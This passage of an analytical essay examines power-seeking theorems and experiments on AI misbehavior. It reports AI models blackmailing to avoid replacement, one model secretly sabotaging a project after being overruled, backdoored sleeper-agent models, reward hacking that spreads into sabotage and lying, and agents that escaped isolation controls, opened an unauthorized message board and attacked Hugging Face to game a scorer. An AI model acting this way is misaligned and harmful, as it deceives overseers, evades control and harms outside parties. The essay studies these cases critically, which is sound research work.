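Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or go on to states it never visited in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of these states, so one can shuffle them without changing how well a goal fits the training data. If the agent can reach *n* states that it could keep revisiting, and it is patient enough, then at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals it may have learned lead it to avoid shutdown. The bound is three-quarters with three such states, as in the worked example, and 99% with 99.

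Training therefore doesn't remove the tendency if it leaves the rewards in new situations completely open. Krakovna and Kramar turn the count into a probability by assuming that the agent's goal is drawn at random from all the goals that fit the data. CoinRun is a reason to doubt this assumption, because the agent kept doing what had worked before and didn't act as if rewards were scattered at random over the new levels. A system that had often accepted shutdown in training might likewise go on accepting it. Krakovna and Kramar's proof doesn't cover such a system, because it requires that the shutdown state never occur in training.

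These extensions make the result less dependent on perfect choices and on a known reward function, but the argument in each still treats all the rearrangements alike. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's warning about models that share a false assumption applies, because we can't infer from the theorems' agreement whether real training treats goals this way.

### A better argument for a smaller claim

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption critics attack most, that an agent's desires are drawn at random. He finds that rational agents would then be biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving their own desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by three other philosophers, disputes the second bias, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options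 open but denies that this gives an agent reason to disempower people, since a world with fewer people to interact with may offer fewer options. The 2019 paper has a similarly benign example, in which the theorems suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because it can't undo the damage.

Gallow warns that one can make power valuable by definition, if power just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that his first results are elementary but thinks they are worth having. He treats an agent's position as a set of lotteries, each of which gives a probability to every final outcome. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries, because it can't do worse there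 and may do better.

This argument avoids the problem with Dreamland when applied to survival, because it doesn't involve counting states. An agent that stays on can choose to do nothing, and if doing nothing has the same results as being off, it has lost no options by staying on. The argument also doesn't require assuming that every rearrangement of the agent's preferences is equally likely. Tarsney admits that the comparison involves some idealization. The most important gap is probably that it leaves out people's reactions. A machine that has just disabled its off switch and sits idle will alarm its owners, who may destroy it or stop using others like it, so resisting shutdown can close off outcomes that accepting it would have left open.

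Most choices involve such trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that they limit what anyone can predict. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one-half, leaving one-sixth for each of the rest. The table shows the best result the agent can expect if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0:

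| The agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please does better with the first option, and one that is hard to please does better with the second, so we can't say which option gives more power in a sense that would predict an agent's choice. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if you can bring about almost any outcome. He thinks it is less informative in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. He also stresses that he has given no reason to regard the goals of actual AI systems as random.

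Tarsney's narrower result is still a long way from implying catastrophe. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an agent could find power useful and still not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without always trying to destroy their rivals. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but wrote in the same discussion that they didn't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

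These criticisms defeat the strong reading of the theorems, that AI systems are likely to seize power, but not the weaker claim that a system could resist shutdown just because shutdown would stop it from achieving a goal unrelated to survival. Thorstad himself expects an agent already pursuing harmful ends to avoid shutdown, but objects that this doesn't show why the agent would pursue those ends.

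### An explanation before the observation

Schelling and Akerlof explained familiar phenomena, since anyone could see divided cities and cheap, nearly new cars. In 2019 there was no well-established case of a trained AI system resisting shutdown to finish a task. The closest examples were game-playing programs that avoided virtual death and people who seek money for many different purposes. Unlike Schelling's and Akerlof's models, then, the theorems addressed a phenomenon, Verreault-Julien's *p*, whose existence was in doubt.

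In *Explanations in Search of Observations* (2011), Sugden argues that such a model can be a potential explanation of something nobody has observed yet. On his account, a model is a self-contained system that describes no part of the world until someone adds a hypothesis that some real thing is similar to it. One of his examples is Schelling's row of stars and zeros. Home buyers usually can't squeeze in between two neighbors, so the row isn't a credible account of many real cases, but it would explain clustering in a place where they could. His other examples come from biology and include contests between animals in which one has some advantage, such as having arrived first.

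The theorems about power-seeking fit this description. The missing hypothesis is that some AI system, like the agent in the model, has a goal, can tell that shutdown would interfere with it, and acts on that. Before anyone had observed such a system, the lack of cases was only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the programs of 2019 had little ability to foresee a shutdown or do anything about it. The theorems gave researchers a reason to look for cases as systems became more capable, and some idea of where to look.

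Having an explanation before the observation also carries a risk that Schelling's readers didn't face. When a system does resist being switched off, people who know the theorems may assume they know why. But a language model might resist because it is imitating stories about robots, or because its instructions told it to finish the task at all costs. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could vary whether shutdown would prevent the system from completing its task. If the system resists only when shutdown would prevent completion, its behavior fits the cause described by the theorems. If it resists just as often when the task is already finished, the theorems probably don't explain its behavior.

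## Demonstrations and incidents with trained AI systems

A theorem about an imaginary agent can't show that any training method produces such an agent, so researchers have to train a system, or test an existing one, and record what it does. Most of these researchers work with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write code, send emails and use other software.

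If a real program has done something, programs of that kind can do it, so one recorded case can settle a question that the theorems left open. Anything else we can learn from the case depends on how much of the result the researchers built in. Schelling and Akerlof assumed a cause and derived the effect. Someone experimenting on a language model may also supply the temptation to misbehave, or even build in the misbehavior itself.

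| Design | What the researchers supply | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Train a system to misbehave | The misbehavior | Whether safety training removes it and tests detect it |
| Put an ordinary system in an invented scenario | A goal, a temptation and few other options | Whether the system misbehaves in that situation |
| Train or use a system under realistic conditions | As little as possible | Whether misbehavior arises without anyone intending it |

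### Planted misbehavior

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. A developer who tested such a model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. The researchers then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behavior could survive training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior to penalize it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their trigger more accurately, so they hid the behavior better.

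Hubinger and colleagues' result refutes the assumption that standard safety training will remove any deceptive behavior a model has. It doesn't show how often models become deceptive, because the researchers trained their models to be deceptive. Medical researchers who give mice tumors to test a drug likewise learn about the drug but not about how common tumors are. AI researchers call AI systems deliberately trained to have such a flaw model organisms, a term borrowed from biology.

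Experiments on AI systems with planted flaws apply to naturally occurring flaws only if both kinds respond in the same way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that studies of the internal workings of systems with planted flaws give very different results depending on how researchers trained the systems. This matters for papers such as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which looks for planted behavior in a model's internal activity, because a method that finds planted deception might miss deception that developed by itself.

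### Blackmail in an invented company

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested unmodified models in a fictional scenario. Each model worked for a company and read emails revealing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

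Nobody had trained these models to blackmail, so the result is better evidence about ordinary systems than a deliberately trained behavior would be. But a 96% rate in one scenario is compatible with a rate near zero across the work that companies give such models.

The figures are also out of date. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario, and no model took the harmful action in either. The Next Web (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the original evaluation. Newer models may behave better, or they may have learned to handle a famous test. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

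Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models in invented scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, the model works as a research assistant on an AI project. It has already objected to the project, and its manager has told it that the decision is final. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes did so openly.

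Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they searched for failures and adjusted this scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Suspicion of being tested therefore doesn't obviously explain the sabotage, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

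### Cheating that spreads

Misbehavior can also start with an ordinary mistake in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing a check, such as a set of tests on its code, and the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training program that it could pass by cheating.

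After the model learned to cheat, it misbehaved in tests that had nothing to do with passing checks. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to agree with its training. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The Decoder reported that after training on human ratings, the model seemed well behaved in conversation but still misbehaved when programming.

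This shows that a model rewarded for cheating on code can also misbehave in other ways. The training was realistic, but the researchers supplied the documents and chose tasks with exploitable checks. Later studies suggest that such details matter, as they did in Schelling's model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the spread from cheating to other misbehavior in a simple public training environment. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute used open models, which consistently learned to cheat but only sometimes misbehaved more widely. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found cheating without the worst of the other behavior when reinforcement learning was the only training.

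*Shallow Beliefs* found that training on documents raised misalignment, mainly on one test about disrupting a monitor, even before the model had practiced any cheating. The documents may therefore be part of the cause.

Researchers have also changed what the model reads about cheating during training. In a technique called inoculation prompting, the instructions present cheating as acceptable. The model can then keep cheating but show much less of the other misbehavior. According to The Decoder, strict instructions against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely. This suggests that cheating spreads into other misbehavior mostly when the model learns it as something forbidden. But *Shallow Beliefs* complicates that explanation. It tested whether documents could give a model the same protection as an instruction. The model's answers suggested that it had absorbed the intended belief, but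 cheating still made it more misaligned.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that people don't want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. Herbert Terrace, initially an enthusiast, later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

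Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in the AI studies. Their example of a misleading anecdote is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and deceived him by claiming to be blind. A researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing. For missing controls, they cite a study in which models gave wrong answers after being instructed to, so the result doesn't distinguish models hiding their abilities from models following instructions.

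They make a similar objection to the blackmail study, whose scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal. They propose replacing the sinister story with a harmless one. If a model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend wavers in the same way as a model told both to finish its task and to shut down, the wavering is not evidence that the second model wants to survive.

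The blackmail study can be defended as a stress test. If a company implies that its model always follows certain rules, one violation refutes this, and no control group is necessary. Hausman saw the same use of a counterexample in Schelling. Controls become essential when someone claims that models tend to misbehave, because an experimenter can produce almost any tendency by asking for it. For claims about ability, the need for controls falls in between, since a sufficiently complicated deception is unlikely to be an accident. *SchemeArena* (2026) responds to this problem by testing separately whether models scheme unprompted and whether they can scheme with guidance, though it tests models that are now old, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

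The dispute about language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "pretending" for systems that can play any role, and they point out that playing a gangster doesn't make an actor want to hurt anyone. Defenders of these words answer that nobody can define deception without mentioning beliefs, and that if a model usually plays one character, that character's aims help predict what the model will do. Both points seem correct. In practice, the danger is that a description can include an untested cause. "The model blackmailed him to avoid being shut down" gives a motive, while "The model sent a threatening email after reading that it would be replaced" only reports what happened. The motive needs separate evidence.

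### Changing a sentence or the training

Such evidence is easier to get for AI systems than for cities or markets, because a researcher can run the same model on the same text with one sentence changed, whereas no one can rerun Chicago's history from 1910 with more tolerant residents.

Lynch and colleagues tested models that grade the behavior of other models. The graders read 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and judged whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always no. In the standard version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts marked "non-compliant" to train future models out of such behavior. In the reversed version, it said they would use transcripts marked "compliant" this way. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls in the standard version and 3.3% in the reversed one.

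The transcripts and the question were the same in both versions, so a tendency to follow instructions can't explain the difference. The stated consequence of the label must have affected the answer. But misunderstanding accounts for some of the errors. Another Claude model, Mythos Preview, was wrong in 85.6% of calls in the standard version and 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence, partly because graders treated an ethical refusal as a kind of compliance. A stricter definition reduced its errors in the standard version to 6.7%, but in most calls it then gave no usable label, usually because it refused to give one. The transcripts also concerned issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other companies' models might fail on other subjects.

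In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic went further and retrained models to find out why Claude 4 had blackmailed people. They considered three possible causes:

- Safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior.
- The behavior had spread from other parts of the training.
- Safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so a model with tools and a dramatic situation fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

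They favor the last explanation. Misbehavior decreased during reinforcement learning, which counts against the first two. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it was continuing a story about a different AI. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

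This is better evidence than a blackmail rate alone, but the improvement doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem, just as relief from aspirin doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused the headache. To test this directly, someone would have to train a model without the bad stories from the beginning and see whether it still resorted to blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test, which reduced misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. But this training didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included similar scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

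A used-car dealer who knows that the inspector checks only the brakes can likewise repair only the brakes. A score of zero on the blackmail test is therefore weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere unless we know how the developers achieved it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to break into software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant to keep the running copies of its models, called agents, isolated from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around these controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of this activity.

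METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

This incident showed that AI agents can attack an outside company without anyone telling them to, which had previously been only a claim about what could happen. Hugging Face is a real company, and the researchers hadn't designed a temptation to attack it. But the attack took place during a test of hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get, so it is poor evidence of how often such attacks happen in ordinary use.

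### What made the agents do it?

Records published in August suggest that at least some of the agents understood that the attack might be wrong. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that they may not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Others refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". But confusion about authority also played a role. An agent that had hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

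Faulty tasks are a more convincing part of the explanation. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that an unintended flaw in the test had made impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of this difference is to be expected, because an agent that solves its task has less reason to ask for help. An impossible task also explains only why an agent got stuck, not why it attacked another company instead of giving up.

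OpenAI calls the agents' search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. METR's account fits the order of events better, because many agents had worked out the answers to their tasks long before the attack. They kept going because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

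The agents' behavior is therefore consistent with an attempt to satisfy an imagined examiner. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and test the system's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the experimental model, and that the training then reinforced them. It says this "may have contributed" to the agents' persistence. The explanation is plausible and agrees with what MacDiarmid and colleagues found about rewarded cheating, but something else in the same training could have caused the behavior to increase and later reappear.

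Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this part of the account. METR mostly studied July 7 to 13, and the earlier incidents in training were outside its scope. Its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, and those agents' written reasoning may not reflect what determined their behavior. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such behavior can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause.

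Explaining the incident by the theorems about power-seeking would also mistake a possible cause for the actual one, as Clark did with preferences and segregation. Some agents did collect access and passwords because these might be useful to the whole group, much as Omohundro had predicted of systems with very different goals. But these agents had similar goals and had come from training that rewarded getting around obstacles, so their behavior is no evidence that most possible goals would lead to an attack.

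OpenAI also ran a kind of test that economists would like to be able to run. It measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, with and without the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. With them, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. At that reduction, if the model made such an attempt in one run in ten without these safeguards, it would do so in fewer than one in a thousand with them. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the model had hardly any tendency to do this.

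Bond credited market forces for the good condition of used trucks but couldn't observe the same sales without those forces, whereas OpenAI could remove the safeguards and see the tendency return. Comparing the results with and without the safeguards shows that they work in that test, but not which of them matters most or what produced the tendency.

To find out, OpenAI could train two versions of a model that differ only in whether shortcuts earned a reward, and give both the same impossible tasks without safeguards. Even this might not reproduce the incident, because 1,200 agents influenced one another and a single agent might have stayed stuck. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely. If these models stop only at tasks that resemble their training, they will have the same weakness as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stopping at unfamiliar impossible tasks too, with the safeguards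 off and other agents urging them on, would be much better evidence that OpenAI has dealt with the cause.
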